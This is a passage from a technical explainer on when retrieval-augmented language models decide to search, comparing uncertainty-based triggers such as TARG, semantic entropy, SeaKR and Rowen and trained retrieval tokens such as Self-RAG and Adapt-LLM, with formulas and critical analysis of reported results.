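ETC's search rate also varied widely. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, it made 1.7 searches per question with Vicuna and beat DRAGIN by 54.5% to 51.0%. In Min and colleagues' test with OLMo-2-7B, another open model, ETC made only 0.25 searches per question and scored 55.0%, about the same as never searching (55.2%). FLARE made 2.8 searches per question in the same test and scored 63.4%.

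### Deciding once, from a short draft

Checking every token takes computation, and a short factual answer may need only one decision about whether to search. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) proposes TARG (Training-free Adaptive Retrieval Gating). The model first writes 20 tokens without any retrieved passages, and the program computes one score from them. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program searches once with the user's question and puts five passages in the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers from memory.

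Wang and colleagues compare three scores, each averaged over the k = 20 positions in the draft:

entropy score = (1/k) Σ Hₜ

margin score = (1/k) Σ exp(−gₜ/3)

variation score = (1/k) Σ (1 − mₜ)

In the margin score, gₜ is the gap between the raw scores, or logits, of the two most likely tokens. This gap equals ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the tokens' probabilities, so each term is the cube root of p₂/p₁. In the Biden example, "Pennsylvania" at 0.35 and "Delaware" at 0.30 give a term of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. For the variation score, the model writes five drafts with some randomness, and mₜ is the share of drafts that have the most common token at position t. The score compares drafts position by position, so one extra word near the start of a draft can make it look different from the others even if it says the same thing.

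Wang and colleagues recommend the margin because entropy becomes less informative in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. This training makes a model put more of the probability on one token. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this effect in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families by raising e to the power of the average entropy, which gives the effective number of plausible next tokens. Tuning cut that number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, the part TARG reads, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, a drop in entropy from about 2.5 to 0.18.

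Once one token has nearly all the probability, entropy stays close to zero, while the margin score still moves noticeably. With only two candidate tokens, the values are:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Margin score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A wider spread does not by itself make a better trigger. For a single token with two candidates, entropy and margin rank cases in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when the program averages over a draft. Suppose one draft has one token at 0.60 and nineteen at 0.999, and a second has all twenty at 0.995. The first has the higher entropy score (0.041 against 0.031), but the second has the higher margin score (0.17 against 0.14). The margin gives more weight to slight doubt spread over many words. A trigger meant to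 catch one doubtful name might do better with entropy.

Wang and colleagues sorted questions by each score and found that closed-book accuracy fell steadily as the margin and variation scores rose. The trend was weaker for entropy, particularly with Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as the sharper of their two models. But their explanation does not fit all the results. If Llama's entropy had shrunk towards zero, the entropy trigger should have fired less often with Llama than with Qwen2.5-7B at the same threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it fired on 52% of TriviaQA questions with Llama and 3% with Qwen.

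The next table gives exact-match scores for Llama, in percent, with the share of questions searched in brackets.

| Test set | Never search | Always search | Entropy | Margin | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 74.4 (52.4) | 83.8 (0.1) | 83.6 (0.1) |
| PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 28.8 (76.0) | 36.6 (10.8) | 36.4 (8.4) |
| Natural Questions | 53.8 | 48.6 | 55.4 (13.2) | 57.6 (0.8) | 56.8 (2.6) |

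Wang and colleagues summarize TARG's benefit as 70% to 90% fewer searches with equal or better accuracy. That saving is relative to searching on every question, which is a weak baseline here because never searching scored higher on all three test sets. The same was true of Qwen with the main retriever.

The margin trigger scored between 0.8 and 3.8 points higher than never searching across the two models, but searching cannot explain all of that gain. On TriviaQA, Llama searched on about one question in a thousand, which could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points, yet the score rose by 3 points. The model always chose the most likely token, so its answers to the other questions should have matched those in the run without search, and something else must have differed between the runs.

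The table also doesn't compare entropy and margin fairly, because the entropy trigger searched far more often in a setting where searching usually hurt. The entropy trigger searched on 52.4% of TriviaQA questions and scored 74.4%, while searching on a random 52.4% would be expected to score about 73.9%. The margin trigger looks similar at a comparable search rate. In a separate test on Natural Questions, it searched on 45% of questions and scored 51.6%, while a random choice of questions would be expected to score about 51.4%.

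Wang and colleagues' error analysis suggests that Llama's margin scores were a poor guide to where search would help. On TriviaQA, high-margin questions where search corrected a wrong answer made up 2.6% of all questions, while those where it made a right answer wrong made up 15.2%. (The threshold in this analysis must have flagged far more questions than the one in the main run.) A better retriever might change that balance.

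The threshold also has to be retuned for each kind of question. When Wang and colleagues chose it on Natural Questions and applied it to TriviaQA, Llama scored 68.2%, close to its score when searching every time. With a threshold chosen for TriviaQA, Llama scored 83.6%.

### Access, cost and timing

The methods differ in what a program must be able to see inside the model, which decides where anyone can use them.

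| | What the program must see | Added computation | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | All next-token probabilities and attention weights | Text written ahead and discarded, often several searches | At any content word, after the model has written further text |
| ETC | All next-token probabilities, plus attention weights for the query | Simple arithmetic, 1.3 searches per question on average | At any content word from the third onward |
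| TARG | Two probabilities per token for the margin, all of them for entropy, only text for variation | One 20-token draft, or five for variation, and at most one search | Once, before the answer |

Su and colleagues acknowledge that DRAGIN won't work through commercial interfaces that hide attention weights. ETC has the same problem unless a developer replaces its query method. TARG's margin score needs only the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and its variation score can work without any probabilities.

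ETC can, in principle, act earlier than DRAGIN, because the entropy at a position is available before the program picks a token there. Li and colleagues report that DRAGIN searched 8.6 tokens later than ETC on average. TARG decides even earlier, but it decides only once, so the program cannot search later if the model runs into difficulty partway through the answer.

Wang and colleagues tried adding later checks by recomputing the margin score at regular intervals. On Natural Questions, with Qwen and a threshold of 0.3, this raised the share of questions that triggered a search from 6% to 88% and the time per question from about 4 to 21 seconds. Accuracy barely changed, at 38.8% against 39.0%. However, the answers were short, so later checks had little to catch.

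Multi-hop questions are harder to handle with a single early decision, because the program can search only with the question itself. On the multi-hop test set MuSiQue, Qwen scored 14.6% without search and 10.0% when it always searched. With the margin trigger, it searched on 1.6% of the questions and scored 15.2%.

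## Judging confidence in the whole answer

TARG's variation score compares drafts position by position, so it treats "Delaware" and "The University of Delaware" as disagreement. A program that waits for complete answers can compare their meanings. It can also examine the hidden states behind the answers, compute the probability of a whole answer, or prompt the model to rate its confidence. These methods make the user wait for at least one closed-book draft, and some need dozens of model calls, but several work with commercial models that return only text.

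### Comparing several answers

Even with random sampling, a model should give much the same answer every time if it knows a fact, and varying answers if it is guessing. A sampling trigger runs the same question through the model several times, scores how well the answers agree, and starts a search if they agree too little.

Suppose a model gives five answers to "Which university did Joe Biden attend?": "University of Delaware", "Delaware", "He went to the University of Delaware", "University of Pennsylvania" and "Syracuse University".

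Lexical similarity compares the words in the answers. One common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two answers, allowing gaps, and divides twice its length by the total number of words in both answers. The average over all ten pairs is 0.34. As with F1, "University of Delaware" and "University of Pennsylvania" score 0.67, more than any other pair, while "University of Delaware" and "Delaware" score only 0.50.

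To compare meanings, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, use a small separate model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. The example then has three groups, and the number of groups is the simplest score. Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to the groups, here with shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which gives 0.95. (The original version also uses the model's token probabilities.)

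Sorting answers into groups is crude because some answers, such as "Olympia" and "Greece", are only partly similar. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the answers as points in a network and give each link a strength between 0 and 1, based on how similar the two answers are. They derive three scores from the network. The values below assume a strength of 1 within a group and 0 between groups.

- **Degree** adds up each answer's similarity to all five answers, itself included. The Delaware answers get 3 each and the other two get 1 each, a total of 11 out of a possible 25. Uncertainty is the missing share, 14/25 or 0.56.
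- **The eigenvalue score** is a graded count of meanings, calculated from the matrix of link strengths. It is 3 here, but it would slide towards 2 if the small model rated "Pennsylvania" and "Syracuse" as increasingly alike.
- **Eccentricity** places the answers on a map, with similar ones close together, and measures how far they lie from the centre. Each Delaware answer is 0.37 from the centre and each of the others is 0.89 away. The combined score, the square root of the summed squares, is 1.41.

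With 20 answers per question, these scores were good indicators of errors. LLaMA-13B answered about 62% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but about 90% of those in the half with the best degree scores. Even three answers per question helped. The method of comparing two answers mattered more than the choice of network score. Checking only for contradictions worked less well, because bad answers need not contradict each other. For example, a model asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating gave answers including "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle".

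Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, used such scores as search triggers. The program followed FLARE's loop but sampled several versions of each drafted sentence and searched when they disagreed. The model, GPT-3 (davinci-002), wrote a question about the missing fact to use as the query. The test was small, with 75 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and three runs per method:

| Trigger | Searches per question | Average F1 |
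|---|---|---|
| Always search | 4.6 | 0.581 |
| Eccentricity | 2.2 | 0.561 |
| Degree, comparing words | 1.9 | 0.524 |

Eccentricity halved the number of searches with little apparent loss of accuracy, but its three runs ranged from 0.525 to 0.594, so we can't tell from this test whether accuracy fell. In a preliminary run on at most 25 questions, it scored 0.605, compared with 0.538 for constant searching. The method needs access only to the text, but it adds several model calls for every sentence. Dhole concedes that always searching may be preferable when a search takes little computation, as with BM25.

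### Errors that repeat

A sampling trigger can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9, five samples all repeat it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Taking 20 samples reduces this to 12%, but if the error has probability 0.99, 20 samples still all repeat it 82% of the time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. Semantic entropy is then zero, its lowest possible value, so no correct answer can look more certain. Across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated correct answers from errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC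 was 0.36 to 0.54, which is near chance or worse.

Using larger models may not solve the problem. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes of larger models.

A second model may help, because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error only 9.6% of the time.

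### Asking in another language or asking another model

Rowen, a method from Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, looks for disagreement that ordinary sampling would miss. The model first reasons through the question and gives an answer. It then writes six paraphrases of the question, answers each in English, translates each into Chinese and answers it again. The same model judges whether each English answer matches its Chinese counterpart. A second model, Qwen-Max, also answers the English paraphrases. The combined score is

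agreement across languages + α × agreement across models

Each agreement figure is the share of the six pairs that match, and α sets the weight of the second model. If the score is too low, the program searches Google with queries based on the paraphrases, and the model revises its reasoning and answer. For the language check alone, the best threshold was 0.6, so the program would keep an answer if four of the six pairs matched and search if only three did.

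Ding and colleagues tested Rowen with GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on StrategyQA. Another language model graded the TruthfulQA answers.

| Method | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without search | 47.9 | 61.4 |
| LUQ, an earlier sampling method | 55.1 | 71.0 |
| Rowen, languages only | 57.4 | 74.0 |
| Rowen, models only | 56.3 | 72.4 |
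| Rowen, both | 59.3 | 75.6 |

The paper reports that Rowen beats the strongest competitor on TruthfulQA by 16.74%. This appears to be the relative gain over a method that scored 50.8, in which several copies of the model debate. LUQ scored higher than that method, and Rowen leads LUQ by 4.3 points. Part of Rowen's gain over plain GPT-3.5 may also come from its first prompt, which asks the model to check whether the question's premise is true.

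A fairer test of the trigger compares Rowen with SAC³, which also compares a model's answers to paraphrased questions but uses only one language. With SAC³ as the trigger, the program searched on 21% to 25% of TruthfulQA questions and scored at most 52.2. Rowen searched on 23% and scored 59.3, so its trigger seems to have picked better questions to search on. Even so, the trigger correctly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only 59% of the time on TruthfulQA and 73% on StrategyQA.

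Disagreement between languages can also be a false alarm if the model knows less in one of them. In tests with open models, Ding and colleagues ran the language check on Qwen models rather than Llama because Llama's Chinese answers were weaker. The check scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA with Chinese but 50.6 with German, perhaps because a model's English and German answers share more mistakes.

Rowen needs only the model's text output, but it makes many requests. The paper reports four to eight model calls per question. That figure must count parallel requests as one call, because the language check alone requires 12 answers.

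### The spread of hidden states

A program can also compare sampled answers by their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token in each of its layers. This requires no separate model to judge meaning. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) samples 20 versions of the next reasoning step and takes the middle-layer hidden state of each version's final token. The model computes this state from all the preceding text, so it roughly summarizes the question and the answer.

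To measure the spread, the program arranges the dot products of all pairs of states in a table called a Gram matrix and calculates its determinant. Geometrically, this is the squared volume of the box that the states span as arrows. For two arrows of length one whose angle has cosine c, it is 1 − c². It is only 0.02 when they almost coincide (c = 0.99), but 0.75 when they point in clearly different directions (c = 0.5). SeaKR adds a small correction to keep the calculation stable and searches when the score exceeds −6. (The scores are negative, so they are evidently logarithms.)

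SeaKR uses the same score to choose a passage. It retrieves three passages, samples again with each one in the prompt, and keeps the passage that gives the smallest spread. At the end, the model answers once from its reasoning steps and once from the collected passages, and SeaKR keeps the answer with the lower uncertainty.

One question was whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. Llama 2 drafted a wrong birth date for Jodorowsky, 7 July 1929, with a score of −4.4, which was above the threshold of −6 and triggered a search. The search engine's top passage was about a newspaper interview and left the score at −4.37. The second passage gave the correct date, 17 February 1929, and lowered the score to −4.91, so SeaKR chose it. The score was still well above the threshold even with the correct date, so it evidently reflects more than whether the model has the fact it needs.

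With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, SeaKR answered 30.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly, against 22.4% for DRAGIN, and led by 27.9% to 23.7% on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, it was only 0.4 points ahead.

Yao and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed or replaced, using 500 questions from each test set. The scores are percentages of exact matches.

| Version | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
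|---|---|---|---|
| Full SeaKR | 31.4 | 27.4 | 25.6 |
| Search at every step | 29.0 | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Always use the top passage | 29.2 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| Word entropy instead of hidden states | 30.0 | 26.2 | 24.8 |

Selective searching gained 12 questions out of 500 on the first test set, but only three and one on the other two. Choosing the passage gained 11, six and four on the same sets. Hidden states beat average word entropy by four to seven questions, a small gain given the extra access they require. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) similarly concludes that simple uncertainty signals can be competitive, drawing on a comparison of 35 methods in *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025).

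SeaKR works only with models whose internals it can access. Each decision about whether to search takes 20 generations, and ranking three passages takes another 60. Yao and colleagues ran the 20 in parallel on one graphics card in about the time of a single generation, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a quantity from hidden states, can avoid the sampling. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes probes whose predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with semantic entropy and take less than a millisecond per token. Probes can also learn directly from correct and incorrect answers. In Tan and colleagues' tests, such probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, much better than semantic entropy. The probes did better on varying errors, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96.

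### Missing and conflicting knowledge

In the Biden example, "Syracuse University" is also correct, because Biden studied law there. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the question, and the answers alone don't show how much. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes separating missing knowledge from ambiguous or conflicting knowledge, and searching only when knowledge is missing.

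Dey and colleagues give two football examples. A model may have seen too little about Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, to name its coach, so it needs to search. For Chelsea, the model's training text includes several coaches from different years. In that case, the researchers suggest, the model should reason for longer so that it can list the candidates and pick the most recent.

Their design uses two probes that read the hidden states from a single pass over the question. One predicts how often the fact appeared in the training text, and the other predicts the entropy of the competing versions of it. If a coach's name appeared three times and no other name did, the count would be low and the entropy zero, so the program would search. If four names appeared 5,000 times each, the count would be high and the entropy would be 1.39, so the model would reason further. When the count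 is high and the entropy is low, the model answers directly.

Dey and colleagues have not yet reported a test of these probes. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, they instead triggered searches using semantic entropy and a score based on word entropy. Semantic entropy improved results by 5.9% over never searching and 3.3% over always searching, while the word-entropy score improved them by 4.7% and 2.1%. Neither signal separates the two kinds of uncertainty, so the experiment supports selective search in general but not the proposed distinction.

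In the Chelsea example, reasoning could not produce the coach's name if the club appointed a new coach after the model's training ended. For facts that change, conflicting knowledge may also be a reason to search.

### The probability of the whole answer

*Decide Then Retrieve*, a method from Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, needs only one draft answer and its token probabilities. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the uncertainty is

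u = −(1/T) Σ log pₜ

Dividing by T stops long answers from looking doubtful merely because they are long. The program searches if u exceeds a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01. These thresholds are strict. Even at 0.01, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be about 0.99 or higher to avoid a search. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.90 has u = 0.036 and triggers a search.

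When the trigger fires, the model writes a short passage on the question from memory. The program searches twice, once with the question and once with this passage, and takes the top five results from each. If the model's passage is wrong, it can spoil only one of the two searches. The program then keeps the three results with the highest value of

cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

where θ₁ is the angle between the result and the question, and θ₂ the angle between the result and the model's passage, when all three are represented as vectors. Chen and colleagues intend this formula to favour results that match both. Compared with simply adding the two cosines, however, it favours lopsided matches. A result with cosines of 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.28, while one with 0.95 and 0.65 scores 0.38, although both pairs add up to 1.6.

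The table gives average exact-match scores, in percent, over nearly 35,000 questions from five test sets. The full method uses a threshold of 0.001.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 22.8 | 31.9 |
| Always search, question only | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| Trigger, question only | 36.0 | 39.6 |
| Always search, both paths | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Trigger and both paths | 37.9 | 40.3 |

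For the smaller model, the second search path accounts for nearly all of the improvement over ordinary retrieval. The trigger could help only a little because it fired on 92% of questions. It helped the larger model more, which searched on 84% of questions and could answer more of them from memory. With a threshold of 0.01, the larger model searched on 71% of questions and scored about the same, 40.3%.

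Compared with always searching, the method adds one model call for the draft answer and another for the passage when it searches. Chen and colleagues also tried asking a model directly whether a search was necessary. The 7B model answered yes on only 0.1% of questions, so its results were almost the same as with no search.

### Asking the model for a confidence figure

Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and sampling multiplies the bill. Sah and colleagues tested a cheaper option called BeyondUncertainty. The model returns a provisional answer and a confidence figure between 0 and 1 in a single call. If the figure is below a threshold, or the program can't read one, the program retrieves up to five passages and calls the model again. Otherwise, it returns the provisional answer.

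The researchers ran 500 questions from each of six test sets in July 2026. They reached three models through an intermediary service, which identified them as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Before the test, they fixed each model's confidence threshold at the value that gave the best F1 on separate validation questions. The threshold was 1.0 for GPT and Gemini, so anything short of complete confidence triggered a search, and 0.9 for Claude. GPT searched on 98.5% of questions, Claude on 75.9% and Gemini on 62.8%.

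| Policy | Average F1 | Tokens per question | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 529 | 0 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 1,202 | 4.97 |
| BeyondUncertainty | 0.483 | 1,540 | 3.95 |

BeyondUncertainty retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than constant searching but used 28.2% more tokens, because the first call used more tokens than skipping passages saved. The search was also easier than in most deployments, because each collection held only 6,000 to 18,000 documents, drawn from the test sets' own material.

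Of the 27,000 runs, 384 failed, 152 because of service errors and 232 because the program couldn't parse the output. Sah and colleagues scored the failed runs as zero. Leaving them out raised the three F1 scores to 0.409, 0.472 and 0.488, in the same order.

The confidence scores were far too high to be read as probabilities. GPT's average confidence was 0.85, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Low confidence also predicted only modestly well whether retrieval would improve an answer, with an AUROC of 0.63.

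Better-chosen searches probably don't explain the whole gain over constant searching. After correction for multiple tests, only three of the 18 combinations of model and test set showed a significant difference, and one of those favoured constant searching. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT searched on every question under both policies, yet scored 0.015 higher with BeyondUncertainty, which is about the size of the average gain. The choice of which questions to search on can't have caused that difference, but different prompts or random variation between runs might have.

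Sah and colleagues also compared BeyondUncertainty with searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions. BeyondUncertainty scored 0.483 and random choice scored 0.459, but the answers for random choice came from the "never" and "always" runs, so this comparison has the same problem.

A separate analysis avoids it by reusing the answers from those two runs for the confidence rule. For Gemini, the rule searched on 62.6% of questions and scored an F1 of 0.500, about the same as always searching. Choosing at random when to search, at Gemini's search rates, would be expected to score about 0.484. So Gemini's stated confidence seems to have helped identify questions where a search could be skipped, even though it was badly calibrated.

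## Models trained to ask for documents

The triggers described so far rely on signals that the model was not trained to give, and many need one or more draft answers first. Developers can instead train a model to output a single token that indicates whether to retrieve documents. The token's meaning depends on the training labels, which may reflect whether documents suit the request or whether that particular model gets the answer wrong without them.

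### Self-RAG's reflection tokens

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, added special tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model emits these reflection tokens in the middle of its text, either to ask for passages or to grade passages and its own sentences. There are four kinds:

| Token | What it judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether the next sentence calls for documents | Yes, no, or continue with the passage already fetched |
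| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the request | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up the sentence | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the response is helpful, true or not | 5 (best) to 1 |

Self-RAG writes an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The model predicts a retrieval token from the request and the answer so far.
2. If the token is "no", the model writes the next sentence from memory.
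3. If it is "yes", the program searches with the request and the previous sentence, and usually fetches five or ten passages. The model handles each passage separately and in parallel. It grades the passage's relevance, writes a candidate sentence, and grades the candidate's support and usefulness.
4. The program scores the candidates, keeps the best two and continues from both. At the end it returns the version with the highest score.

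The score of a candidate adds the probability of its text to a weighted sum of the grades:

score = p(text) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Each grade comes from the probabilities of the possible tokens, not just from the token the model emits. Relevance is the probability of "relevant" divided by the combined probability of "relevant" and "irrelevant". Support is the probability of "fully" plus half that of "partially". Usefulness is a probability-weighted average in which the ratings 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

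Suppose one passage covers Joe Biden's student years in Delaware and another covers his later post at the University of Pennsylvania. In this example, with invented numbers, the Delaware sentence has a text probability of 0.4 and a support grade of 0.85, while the Pennsylvania sentence has a higher text probability of 0.7 but a support grade of 0.35. If both have a relevance of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.8, the Delaware sentence scores higher, 2.55 to 2.35.

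Developers can change the weights without retraining. On ASQA, a higher weight on support made citations more precise but lowered a measure of fluency. Developers can also discard any sentence the model marks as unsupported.

They can adjust how often the model searches, too. Instead of waiting for the model to emit "yes", the program can search whenever

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) > δ

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks to encourage retrieval, so the program searched even when "no" was almost four times as likely as "yes". They set it to 0 for ASQA, where answers need citations, which made the program search at every opportunity.

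### Where the labels came from

Labelling every sentence by hand would have cost too much, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 4,000 to 19,000 examples for each kind of token. They then trained a second copy of Llama 2 7B, the critic, to imitate those labels. On held-out examples, the critic matched GPT-4 on 94% of retrieval and support labels, 80% of relevance labels and 74% of usefulness labels.

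The critic then annotated about 150,000 pairs of requests and reference responses. Roughly two thirds were general instructions and conversations, and the rest came from collections that require factual knowledge, such as Natural Questions. Where the critic predicted that documents would help, the program searched and inserted a passage, preferring one that supported the reference sentence. The researchers trained the generator, the model that users would run, to predict the annotated text one token at a time, but excluded the inserted passages from the training objective. The generator learned to produce the reflection tokens itself, so it doesn't need the critic when it answers.

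The generator never tries to answer a question from memory during this process. GPT-4 had to judge whether documents from the web would help produce a better response. In the prompt's worked examples, a request for the capital of France gets a "yes", with the explanation that the fact is widely known but documents can still help. Requests to write a short story, unscramble a sentence or find the area of a circle get a "no".

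The retrieval label therefore reflects GPT-4's view of the request. The 7B and 13B models learned from the same labels, although the larger one presumably knows more. *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) separates four questions: whether the user wants outside information, whether the request calls for facts, whether the answer changes over time, and whether the model already knows it. Self-RAG's label is closest to the second.

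That is reasonable for a system that has to cite sources, since even a well-known fact needs a citation. Asai and colleagues define the token in terms of a need for factual grounding, but later writers have read more into the token. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Self-RAG among methods in which a model examines its own confidence and searches when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge.

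The researchers' checks did not test that reading. They compared 20 of GPT-4's retrieval labels with their own judgment and agreed with 95%, but they were following the same instructions as GPT-4. Human annotators separately checked the relevance and support tokens in 50 samples of Self-RAG's output and mostly agreed with them, but did not assess the retrieval token. One of the errors they found was about who wrote a book called *The Lie*. The search returned a passage about *Lying*, by Sam Harris, and the model named Harris and marked its answer as fully supported.

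### What the original experiments showed

The table gives percentages of correct answers for PopQA and TriviaQA, an automatic factuality score for biographies, and the share of reference answers found in responses to ASQA. The last column shows how well the citations match the text.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | Biographies | ASQA | ASQA citations (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no search | 29.3 | 74.3 | 71.8 | 35.3 | – |
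| ChatGPT with passages | 50.8 | 65.7 | – | 40.7 | 65.1 / 76.6 |
| Alpaca 13B with passages | 46.1 | 66.9 | 77.7 | 34.8 | 2.0 / 3.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training pairs, with passages | 48.7 | 57.3 | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 / 7.5 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 / 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 80.2 | 31.7 | 70.3 / 71.3 |

The fourth row is the most informative comparison because that model learned from the same requests and responses as Self-RAG, but without passages or reflection tokens. Self-RAG 7B beat it by six points on PopQA and nine on TriviaQA, and had far better citations. Self-RAG 7B was not more accurate on ASQA, where Alpaca 13B, an instruction-tuned Llama 2, beat both versions of Self-RAG.

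These scores show little about the decision to search, since the thresholds made the model search often. The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, show that much of Self-RAG's benefit came from learning to use passages and to choose between them. With 50,000 training examples, accuracy fell markedly when the researchers trained the model without passages, or with passages but without reflection tokens. Always using the top passage, instead of choosing among candidates, caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA. Leaving support out of the score lowered performance on ASQA.

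Asai and colleagues also raised δ to make the model search less. Accuracy fell only slightly on PubHealth, a set of health claims to label true or false, but fell more on PopQA, which they had restricted to 1,399 questions about subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a month. Models rarely know the answers to such questions, so skipping almost any search is likely to lower accuracy. The researchers did not compare using the token to choose which searches to skip with skipping the same number at random.

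On PopQA and TriviaQA, only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers were missing from the passages it had received, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models. Self-RAG evidently seldom answers from memory once it has passages, which makes it more vulnerable when a needless search returns bad ones.

### Later tests of the retrieval token

*RetrievalQA* (Zhang, Fang and Chen, 2024) contains 1,271 questions about recent events, obscure subjects and invented personal diaries. It includes only questions on which GPT-4's closed-book answer shared no words with the reference answer, so a good trigger should search on nearly all of them. Self-RAG 7B searched on nearly all of them at a threshold of 0.25, on 23% at 0.5 and on none at 0.75. When it searched only if it generated its retrieval token unprompted, it searched on 0.4%. Its accuracy was 31.9% when it always searched and 6.0% when it never did.

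In the same test, the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 7B requested a search on 80% of the questions when prompted to say whether it needed one. Self-RAG's token may still rank questions sensibly, but it needs a tuned threshold to decide when to search.

The comparison with random choice comes from *KBM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Self-RAG 7B averaged 44.6% across 11 test sets when its token determined which questions to search on, and 45.6% when the program picked the same number of questions at random. Six of the sets are in Chinese, which puts a model trained mostly on English at a disadvantage. But the token also did slightly worse than random choice on the five English sets, averaging 57.3% against 58.7%.

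The same researchers tested Self-RAG on FreshQA, which groups questions by how quickly their answers change. Self-RAG searched on 56% of questions with fast-changing answers and 55% of those whose answers never change. One would expect similar rates if the model produces its retrieval token mainly in response to factual questions, since both groups consist of them.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tested the token as a detector of wrong answers on 1,100 factual questions, without running any searches. Self-RAG was wrong on 86% of the questions where the token would have triggered a search and on 75% of those it would have answered from memory. The token therefore carries only a little information about what the model doesn't know.

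### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Labels can instead come from the model being trained. To build Adapt-LLM, described in *When to Retrieve*, Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024) had Llama 2 7B answer every question in a training set from memory and compared its answers with the references. For each correct answer, they created one training example, the question followed by the reference answer. For each wrong answer, they created two. The first trains the model to respond to the question with a special token requesting documents, and the second trains it to give the answer when shown the question with a passage containing that answer.

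They then trained Llama 2 on these examples. The trained model either answers a question or emits the special token. If it emits the token, the program fetches the best-matching Wikipedia passage and asks the question again with that passage. The researchers trained one version on Natural Questions, where 75% of the questions were labeled with the special token, and another on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, where 87% were. They tested both on PopQA against models trained on the same data to use a passage always or never.

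| Training data | Never search | Always search | Adapt-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.4 | 35.9 | 36.8 |
| SQuAD | 21.2 | 36.6 | 38.2 |

Adapt-LLM scores only slightly higher than a model that always searches, but it seems to choose well when to search. The SQuAD version asked for documents on 84% of PopQA questions. Searching for a random 84% of them should give a score of about 34%, four points lower than Adapt-LLM's.

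Adapt-LLM tended to request a passage for questions that were hard to answer without one. On those questions, the model trained never to search was right only 9.9% of the time, and the passage raised accuracy to 33.4%. When Adapt-LLM answered directly, it was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% on the same questions for the model trained always to search. It requested passages more often for obscure subjects, although it was never given data on how popular each subject was.

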